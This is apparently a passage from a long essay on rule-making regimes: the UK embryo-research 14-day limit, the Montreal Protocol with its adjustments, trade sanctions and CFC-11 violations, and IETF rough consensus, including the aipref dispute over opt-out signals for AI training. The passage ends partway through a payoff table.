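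Parliament can revise the Act by an ordinary majority and has done so several times. In 2008 it added rules for embryos that combine human and animal material, which turned out to have little scientific use. In 2015 it allowed doctors to alter embryos to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Patients can now store embryos for up to 55 years, whereas the committee wanted a maximum of ten. None of these changes altered the 14-day limit. A committee of MPs reviewed the law in 2005 and concluded that Warnock's approach to the embryo's status was still the most ethically sound and pragmatic, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

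### How the limit spread

No treaty sets a limit on embryo research. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that many countries, especially in Europe and North America, adopted their own versions of the 14-day limit. BBC Science Focus's *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists Japan, China and the Netherlands among the places that observe it. Germany went further in 1990 and banned research that harms embryos.

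The 14-day limit came from the United States, where a federal ethics board proposed it as a condition for research in 1979, five years before Warnock's report. Kheriaty's critique, *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, recounts that the board's charter expired before it had approved any projects. Federal rules still required its approval, so the government could not fund the work until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. The 14-day limit never became law in the United States, but privately funded scientists there follow it by custom.

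Britain and the United States began with the same 14-day limit but ended up with very different systems. Britain had a licensing body with a legal duty to decide on applications, while American policy kept changing with the party in power. The limit alone did not produce a settlement. Other differences also mattered, notably the much fiercer American conflict over abortion.

### When laboratories caught up

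During the limit's first 26 years as law, embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days, according to Progress Educational Trust. Nobody had to stop an experiment that could have continued, so perfect compliance in those years doesn't show that the rule restrained anyone.

In 2016, one team in Britain and another in the United States grew embryos for nearly two weeks. Both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. Continuing would have been a crime for the British team, but the American team faced no such law, so its decision to stop is better evidence that the limit had become a norm among scientists. The need to publish probably encouraged compliance, as it had after Asilomar.

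Pressure to change the rule grew soon afterwards. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments. It recommended public engagement to inform any changes in regulation, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Human embryo research*. National laws did not change, but scientists in countries without a legal limit lost the profession's clearest statement against growing embryos for longer.

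In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* gives the reasons. The third and fourth weeks are a "black box" in which some miscarriages and congenital diseases may begin. Researchers have very little tissue from those weeks, but after about 28 days they can learn more from tissue that women donate after abortions. Thompson also argued that if embryo research is lawful, scientists should learn as much as possible from each embryo. Applicants would have to justify every extra day rather than receive general permission up to day 28.

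Some opponents reject all embryo research. Others accept the present rule but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before they ask for a longer limit.

Public opinion on extending the limit is unclear. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, accused the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition to looser research rules among respondents to its public consultation. But those respondents may not represent the public, because people choose whether to reply and campaigns can produce many replies. In a 2023 public dialogue, most participants supported some extension if regulation stayed strict. However, a research consortium that studies early human development helped commission the dialogue, and the organisers recommended talking to more people.

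The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, has since tried to do this. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes a group of more than 100 people, chosen to reflect the British population, who would spend 25 hours learning about and discussing the rule. Another 135 people had already taken part in smaller conversations. The council planned to publish the results in autumn 2026 along with its own review. It was still asking whether it was time to revisit the rule when it updated its *Public dialogue* page on 3 December, and Parliament has not changed the limit.

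Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. Warnock's committee had split nine to seven on the same issue 42 years earlier. The new law keeps the 14-day limit, although in 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands had supported 28 days.

### Embryos without fertilisation

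A limit counted in days from fertilisation cannot be applied to embryo-like structures made without fertilising an egg. Scientists can now make such structures from stem cells, and in 2023 an Israeli team made some that looked much like an embryo at day 14. Nobody knows whether these structures could develop into a baby. Thompson notes that the 1990 Act does not explicitly regulate them. British scientists have followed a voluntary code since 2024, and the Nuffield Council has recommended moving from such codes to legislation over time.

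The Act ran into a similar problem with cloning. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in 2001 a judge ruled that it therefore did not cover embryos made by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. Parliament hurriedly banned anyone from placing such an embryo in a womb. In 2003 Britain's highest court decided that the Act had always covered cloned embryos.

The 14-day limit is far easier to check than the purpose-based definitions in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but it is less likely to cover something new.

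### A bargain or a convenience?

Supporters see the limit as a compromise that let research go ahead with public consent. Sarah Devaney, who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group, calls it "remarkable in standing the test of time" in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2025). On a more sceptical reading, scientists accepted an arbitrary limit when they could not yet grow embryos for 14 days and asked to extend it once they could, roughly as the three dissenters of 1984 had predicted.

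The timing supports the sceptics. The stem cell society changed its position only five years after embryos were first cultured close to the limit, and the British regulator followed three years later. But the sceptics overlook how useful the rule was before 2016, when it did not yet restrict anyone's experiments. In 1985 most of the MPs who voted wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and the time limit helped supporters of the research promise that scientists would not be free to do as they liked.

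Scientists have also kept the promise to stop at 14 days for the ten years since it began to restrict their research, and those who want more time have asked Parliament for it. A rule can be durable even if its limit changes, provided the people bound by it keep to the old limit until it does. The proposed limit of 28 days is still a large step. It is later than every dated limit in the evidence that Warnock's committee described, including the one from people who thought only the embryo's capacity to feel pain mattered. The case for it rests on what scientists could learn in the extra two weeks, whereas the committee looked for a stage in the embryo's development at which to set the limit.

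## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Unlike limiting embryo research, which Britain could do alone, protecting the ozone layer required countries to act together, because the gases that destroy ozone spread through the whole atmosphere. A country that stopped releasing them would still be harmed by other countries' emissions. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to cut the production and use of these gases.

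### What scientists knew in 1987

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 11 to 50 km up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that chemists developed around 1930 as safe refrigerants. They neither burn nor poison people, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, foams and solvents for electronics. But because they are so stable, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens there:

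1. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
3. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free.
4. The chlorine attacks another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands before it ends up in a harmless compound.

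The most common CFC lasts about a century in the air. If all emissions stopped, roughly 60% of the gas would still be there fifty years later, so waiting for proof of harm was risky.

The scientific evidence of the threat to the ozone layer was incomplete when countries signed the treaty. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and some researchers blamed winds or solar activity. Aircraft measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

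### A modest first agreement

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research and to "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. Governments had failed to agree on limits because each side proposed rules it had already adopted. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted CFCs in aerosols and wanted a worldwide aerosol ban. The European Community had capped its CFC production capacity and wanted a worldwide cap, which would have cost its firms little because they had capacity to spare.

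Du Pont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the rest of the industry had long opposed regulation. In 1986 the American producers and users accepted international limits on growth because they expected new rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. European firms suspected the Americans of having substitutes ready and hoping to take their markets.

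The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, though some of President Reagan's officials opposed this. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, and cost it $21 billion. Even if no other country acted, American cuts would bring $1.4 trillion in benefits. At first, the European Community would accept little more than a freeze. West Germany wanted deeper cuts, but Britain and France resisted them.

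Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, helped broker a compromise in small meetings of leading delegates. Industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. They would also freeze three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Halving emissions was too little to stop chlorine from building up, so almost everything depended on strengthening the treaty later. Tolba later called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, as The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* recalls.

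### How the parties tightened the limits

The parties strengthened the treaty within three years, and again two years later.

| Meeting | Cut in industrial countries' use of the original CFCs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | 50% | 1998 |
| **London, 1990** | 100% | 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | 100% | 1996 |

They could move this fast because the treaty has two revision procedures. To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. But to change the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, they need only an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided the majority includes most of the industrial countries and most of the developing ones. An adjustment binds every party without new ratification, including any that voted against it. A government that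 can't accept it has to leave the treaty.

In 1995, for example, the parties tightened a cap on HCFCs, which destroy less ozone than the CFCs they had replaced in many uses. The cap depended partly on a percentage of each country's past CFC use, and *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the parties only had to replace "three point one" with "two point eight". The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995) records that they adopted the change on 7 December and that it took effect the following August.

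In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote still matters, because a government that threatens to block a change knows the others could outvote it. The double majority prevents rich and poorer countries from imposing limits on each other. States also knew roughly what they were risking when they joined, since an adjustment can change the pace of a phase-out but can't add new chemicals.

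Expert panels advise the parties on how strict the limits can be. One reviews the science at least every four years, and another reviews the effects of ozone loss on health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports which substitutes work, what they cost and when each industry could switch. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett explains that many of this panel's members work in the industries concerned or regulate them. This gives them practical knowledge, and the people who have to carry out a new limit have usually helped judge whether it is feasible.

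Barrett also describes a feedback between the panel and the market. Once the panel finds that a substitute works, the parties can ban the old chemical. Companies that expect a ban have a reason to develop the next substitute, because the ban will create customers for it. The danger is that a company's experts could favour its products or say that a change is impossible. But companies that sold substitutes wanted faster phase-outs than companies that used the old chemicals, so the panel heard from both sides.

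### Money and time for poorer countries

Developing countries had released few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to comply but promised no specific funding. China and India, which hoped to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, did not join.

In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory would cost $2 million with CFCs and $3 million without them, the fund can pay the extra $1 million. Industrial countries contribute on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Industrial and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had to end their use of CFCs by 2010.

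### How trade limits changed the incentives

The treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and outsiders, and restricts trade in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Without such a ban, a CFC factory could move to a country outside the treaty and sell to its old customers. Barrett argues that the ban also changed the kind of problem that states faced.

Suppose ten countries release CFCs. Stopping costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten stop, each gets 10 − 5 = 5, but a country that stops alone loses 4. If the other nine have already stopped, the tenth gets 5 by stopping too and 9 by continuing. Each country is better off by 4 if it continues, whatever the others do, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

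Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for every member.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Staying out, no trade limits | Staying out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **5** | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **9** | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Trade limits turn the dilemma into a coordination problem with a tipping point. A country breaks even by joining when four others have joined, and it gains when five or more have. No country wants to join first, but once membership passes the tipping point, every remaining country wants to join and no member wants to leave.

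Countries still need a way to reach that point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986. In the ten-country example, a similar clause could require six countries to ratify. A country could then ratify safely, because it would have no obligations until five others had also ratified, and it would then prefer to be a member.

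The result depends on how much the trade limits hurt outsiders. If an outsider lost only 0.4 per member, it would lose 3.6 with nine members, which is less than the 4 it saves by staying out, so the dilemma would remain. The limits can also hurt members. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's work, includes the trade that members lose with outsiders. If each member in the example loses 1 for every country still outside, joining is better than staying out only when at least seven others have joined.

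In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested a related game in the laboratory. Players voted on whether to tie trade to contributions to a public good. Groups tried this link less often when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when one vote was enough, but they were more likely to coordinate and did better overall.

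The treaty's history broadly fits the theory. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. According to Barrett's Policy Exchange chapter, the parties never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because members feared losing business to outsiders and so had their own reasons to carry it out. The parties dropped a further plan to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, because experts found it unworkable.

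But trade limits don't fully explain why countries joined. China and India joined only after the others had promised money. The American estimates also suggest that the United States, unlike the countries in the example, would have gained by acting alone. The tipping-point model therefore explains the later joiners better than it explains the United States, which pushed hardest for the treaty.

### Results

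All 198 states and other parties eligible to join have ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. This record is unusual, since most treaties that researchers have evaluated miss their aims. Many of the banned chemicals also warm the climate. In *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett (2016) cites research showing that the protocol cut greenhouse gas emissions four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change aimed to.

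The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases that deplete it last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The panel has published a summary of its next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

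The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to a powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine as it did in 2000. That article projects that the hole will recover in the 2070s.

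An exemption in the protocol may be slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% would escape. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

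The treaty also cost some people money, including American asthma patients, who had to pay more when patented inhalers replaced cheap ones that used CFCs. The largest group it protected was the people who will avoid skin cancer, many of whom had no say because they were not yet born in 1987.

### The illegal CFC-11

The protocol has no inspectors of its own. Each party reports how much it produces, imports and exports, and scientists can compare the totals with measurements of the air. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, were falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010.

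Measurements suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had returned roughly to their level before the increase.

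The cheating went on for about six years before scientists exposed it. Companies were responsible, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once they had embarrassed it abroad. A government that ran such a scheme itself might have been harder to persuade to stop. But even a hostile government could not have hidden the gas, just as no country could hide the fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test.

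The parties generally treat a breach as a problem to fix. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production, they limited its exports while donors paid to close its plants, the last of which shut in 2000. This worked partly because Russia had admitted the problem and wanted the money.

### Was ozone an easy case?

DeSombre (2000) calls the experience "remarkably particular" in the title of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, and many scholars doubt that the protocol can serve as a model. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages: a danger that people could easily understand, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett likewise calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and were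 also best placed to sell the replacements.

Some of the advantages that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed appeared only after governments began to act. Du Pont had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Chemists already knew the most promising compounds, but these cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs stayed legal. Within months of the protocol's signing, rival producers agreed to share the cost of testing the new compounds for toxicity. Electronics companies, which had considered CFC solvents hard to replace, found other cleaning fluids and then ways to solder circuit boards without having to clean them afterward.

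The rules therefore helped produce substitutes, though they could not have done so as quickly if the chemistry had been much harder. The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide added to the treaty in 1992, supports the sceptics. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, apart from exempt uses such as treating shipped goods for pests. But Californian strawberry growers said the alternatives did not work well enough, and the United States obtained exemptions for them until 2016. These growers were covered by the same treaty, but they would gain nothing from selling a replacement.

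The Montreal Protocol is evidence that a believable deadline can speed up work on substitutes that engineers already have some idea how to make, especially if the companies that must stop selling the old product can profit from the new one. It is much weaker evidence about technologies for which nobody has a substitute in mind.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't harm ozone. But some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. Industrial countries are to cut them by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, where air conditioning matters most, have until 2047. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

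The parties were using an ozone treaty to control gases that do not deplete ozone. This made sense because the treaty had caused much of the demand for HFCs and already had the panels, fund and reporting system needed to control them. Adding HFCs required an amendment, however, which binds only the states that ratify it. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). Iran, Iraq and Qatar are among those that have not. The ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified begins only in 2033, so most countries joined well before it could hurt them, although some may have had it in mind. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they held patents on the next generation of refrigerants.

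Funding has become harder to agree on. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026), the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029. The parties returned to Kigali in November 2026 and settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

The parties also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product and are supposed to destroy. The Ozone Secretariat says the amount in the air still does not match what countries report. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. But they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. Without those stations, scientists may be able to tell that someone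 is releasing a banned gas but not where it comes from.

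## Internet standards written by open working groups

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to restrict trade to discourage countries from staying outside it. The internet's basic standards rarely need such a penalty, because a computer that doesn't follow them usually can't communicate with the others. A network protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages between machines. Under version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), for example, bytes 17 to 20 of each packet of data hold its destination address. A manufacturer could put the address somewhere else, but other companies' equipment would then misdirect or discard the packets.

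Choosing a protocol is therefore mostly a coordination problem, though companies may still quarrel because their products or patents suit different formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers, writes most of the internet's core protocols. It has no formal membership and no power to make anyone use its standards.

### How the IETF decides

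A standard usually goes through five steps:

1. Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, on the IETF's website. Individuals submit more than 1,000 a year, according to Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. A draft lapses after six months unless its author updates it.
2. If enough people want to work on a problem, the IETF's steering group can set up a working group with a written charter and deadlines. Anyone can take part by joining its mailing list.
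3. The working group adopts a draft as its starting point and revises it in public, online and at meetings. The chairs must confirm on the mailing list whatever a meeting seemed to agree, so that people who weren't in the room can object.
4. When the chairs think the text is ready, they issue a "last call" for objections. If it survives, the steering group invites comments from the whole IETF and decides whether to approve it.
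5. The IETF publishes the standard free of charge. To reach the highest grade, a standard needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together. Companies decide for themselves whether to build it into their products.

IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", which allows a chair to go ahead despite objections. Under a consensus rule between states, one formal objection can block a decision. The guide *How the IETF works* cites 1998 guidelines under which 51% support is too little, 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides whether anything in between is sufficient.

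Vote percentages mean little when anyone can attend, since a company could win by sending more employees. Chairs therefore often ask people to hum for or against a proposal. A hum shows roughly how strong each side is without producing a number that the winners can treat as final. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the IETF's best-known account of the practice, describes the hum as a way to start a discussion of the objections. If a hundred people like a design and five point out a flaw that nobody has answered, there is no rough consensus. Once the group has examined the objection and found good reasons to live with it, the chair can proceed even if those five people are still unhappy.

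This prevents a lone holdout from demanding large concessions in return for its consent, which Buchanan and Tullock saw as the main drawback of unanimity. But it gives the chair a lot of discretion, and IETF participants disagree about how the chair should use it. In a 2013 review of Resnick's draft, one reader complained that it changed existing practice while appearing to explain it, because the older guidelines simply let the group's "dominant view" prevail.

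Someone who thinks a chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal to the manager responsible for that technical area, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers. The first appeal must come within two months of the decision. Someone who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can complain to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation.

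### The revolt of 1992

Until 1992 the Architecture Board approved the standards. The internet was growing so fast that engineers expected to run out of addresses. In June 1992, after a meeting in Kobe, Japan, the board proposed basing the next version of IP on a protocol from the International Organization for Standardization. Many governments and telephone companies supported that organisation's family of network protocols, which competed with the internet's own. IETF engineers were working on several other designs and felt that the board had overruled them without consulting them.

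They protested at the IETF's next meeting, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July. David Clark of MIT, a former chief architect of the internet's protocols, showed a slide there that became the IETF's unofficial creed: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means a working program, which shows whether a design is practical in a way that argument can't.

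The board withdrew its proposal, and a new working group redesigned the institution. The steering group, whose members work more closely with the working groups, took over the power to approve standards from the board, which kept a role in appeals. A nominating committee now chooses the members of both bodies. Its ten voting members are volunteers picked by lot from regular participants, with no more than two from the same employer.

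The revolt made the IETF's decisions more acceptable to the people who had to carry them out, but it didn't solve the address problem quickly. The IETF published IPv6, its own replacement for IPv4, in December 1995, and the world is still moving to it.

### Forty years of use

The internet has run on IPv4 and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) since 1 January 1983, and the rules for email and domain names are about as old. Engineers have revised all of them many times while keeping new equipment compatible with old. In 2022, the IETF replaced the 1981 TCP specification with one that included four decades of corrections.

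The IETF is only partly responsible for the success of Internet standards. TCP and IP are older than the IETF, and they spread at first because the US Defense Department ordered every computer on its research network to switch to them. Others adopted them voluntarily once the network was large enough that they wanted to join.

The IETF has even had some success where users could gain by breaking the rules. In October 1986 so many computers were resending lost packets that the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The remedy was to make each sender slow down when packets went missing. A sender that doesn't slow down can take more than its share of the capacity, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Most computers follow the rule because a few companies and projects write the networking software and hardly any users change it.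 Those developers also have reason to care about the whole network, since their customers would suffer if it jammed.

### IPv6, security and the large firms

IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person, while IPv6 allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. At the end of 2025, thirty years after the first IPv6 standard, still only 45% to 50% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6. The share was around three-quarters or more in France, Germany and India, and far lower in many other countries.

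IPv4 and IPv6 aren't directly compatible, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4, or pay for translation, until almost all other networks have moved. An early adopter that runs both pays more to reach the same people as before, and its costs fall back only when it can switch IPv4 off. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made waiting easier. A coordination problem can thus keep networks on an old standard for decades. Networks moved sooner when they had their own reasons, as the Indian mobile company Jio did when it needed addresses for hundreds of millions of new customers. The scarcity of IPv4 addresses has also begun to cost money. Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

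Security came late because the early designers were connecting researchers who mostly trusted one another. The 1982 email standard let a sender claim any address. Networks likewise accepted routing information from other networks without checking it, so in February 2008 a company trying to block YouTube in Pakistan cut off access to the site for much of the world for about two hours. The IETF has since written protections for email and routing, but operators have had to add them to equipment already in use.

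Some of these protections mainly help people outside the network that adopts them. Attackers often flood a victim with packets that carry forged return addresses. In 2000 the IETF advised internet providers to block such packets as they leave their networks. Each provider bears the cost of protecting others this way, and many still haven't done it. The IETF can't inspect providers or punish them for ignoring its advice.

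Participants officially speak for themselves, but most have employers who pay for their time and travel. For many years Cisco engineers wrote more IETF standards than engineers at any other company, and staff of Huawei, Google and Ericsson have also been prominent. Employer funding brings in the people who will write the software. It also means that a small publisher or a disability group is free to attend but may be unable to pay for the years of work that a standard takes.

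### A signal for AI companies

In January 2025 the IETF applied this method to a dispute over AI. Companies train models on text and images that programs called crawlers collect from websites. Since 1994 sites have used a file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) describes this as a system of clear signals and good manners. But the file covers only which pages a crawler may fetch, not how the crawler's owner uses them. A site that wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training has to find and follow each company's separate instructions.

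The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* required the new working group to define a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to web content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It excluded technical enforcement and any auditing of AI training. The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, had until August 2025 to finish the work.

The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) was initially optimistic, saying that publishers and AI companies had different interests but both wanted clearer communication. Disagreement arose over a category called "AI use", which covered what happens after training. This includes grounding, in which many AI products look up web pages when a user asks a question and write an answer from them. Open Future (2026), a digital-policy organisation, recounts that several participants found the category far too broad and wanted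 to limit the vocabulary to training. The working group's chairs replied that the charter also covered use.

The group's last call in September 2025 failed, and the steering group's area director postponed the deadline by a year. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the November meeting, describes the group as "back to square one". Participants were then considering a broad category for all "automated processing". Some publishers wanted it so that they wouldn't have to foresee every new use of their work. Opponents feared that a site could use it to refuse screen readers for blind people, and the group dropped it for the time being.

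Search was nearly as hard, because search engines now use AI to rank pages. Participants worried that a site that refused AI training might vanish from search results. At a three-day meeting in Toronto in April 2026, two participants cited data suggesting that AI products were replacing traditional search traffic and sending fewer visitors to small publishers (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). They also warned that AI answers could damage publishers' reputations by garbling their work into "Frankenstein recipes". Others thought that controlling how people use published information would break the basic bargain of the open web. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defends automated collection as a tool that journalists, researchers and watchdogs rely on.

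The Toronto meeting also showed that a poll does not necessarily settle a standard's wording. Participants strongly preferred a definition of training that covered all AI models, but by October the draft covered only generative models, which produce content such as text and images. It left out models that only classify or rank.

The working group had not finished the standard by the end of August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes* reports that the vocabulary draft of 14 September still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. According to Cooper, the group had made progress on defining training and had provisionally agreed on most of a definition for search, but was still divided over AI use.

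### Four companies move first

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, posted his own draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It lets a site write robots.txt rules for an imaginary crawler whose name stands for AI training. Every participating company follows those rules as if they were addressed to it. Many crawlers can already read rules in this form. A site that adds no such rules expresses no preference.

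Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to support the signal, although the working group had not yet discussed it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Anthropic had begun work on supporting it, that the others would follow over the next few months or in 2027, and that Meta was supportive but had made no commitment. The signal doesn't apply to content that companies have already collected.

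The companies will also interpret the same line differently. Unless a site gives Google separate instructions, Google will treat a refusal of training as also refusing grounding in its Gemini apps, so the site could lose links and visitors there. Microsoft will offer a separate choice for grounding, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*.

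Alex Springer is the technical lead of SPUR, a coalition that the Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times and other British publishers launched in 2026. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Springer accuses the companies of using their combined weight to force through a de facto standard that falls far short of what publishers need. Supporting a draft early does not in itself break with the traditions of the IETF, which has always respected people who build something before the debate is over. But running code is supposed to show that a design works, and in this case the companies that the rule is meant to restrain chose which part of it to adopt.

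### Where interests conflict

Agreeing on one label for "no training" is a coordination problem, which the companies solved within about two months of the group's August meeting. But AI companies and publishers have conflicting interests over what the label should cover. Suppose any shared signal is worth 1 to each side because it prevents confusion and lawsuits, and extending it to AI answers would shift a further 3 from AI companies to publishers.

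| | Publishers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared signal** | 0 | 0 |
| **Signal for training only** | 1 | 1 |
| **Signal for training and AI answers** | 4 | −2 |

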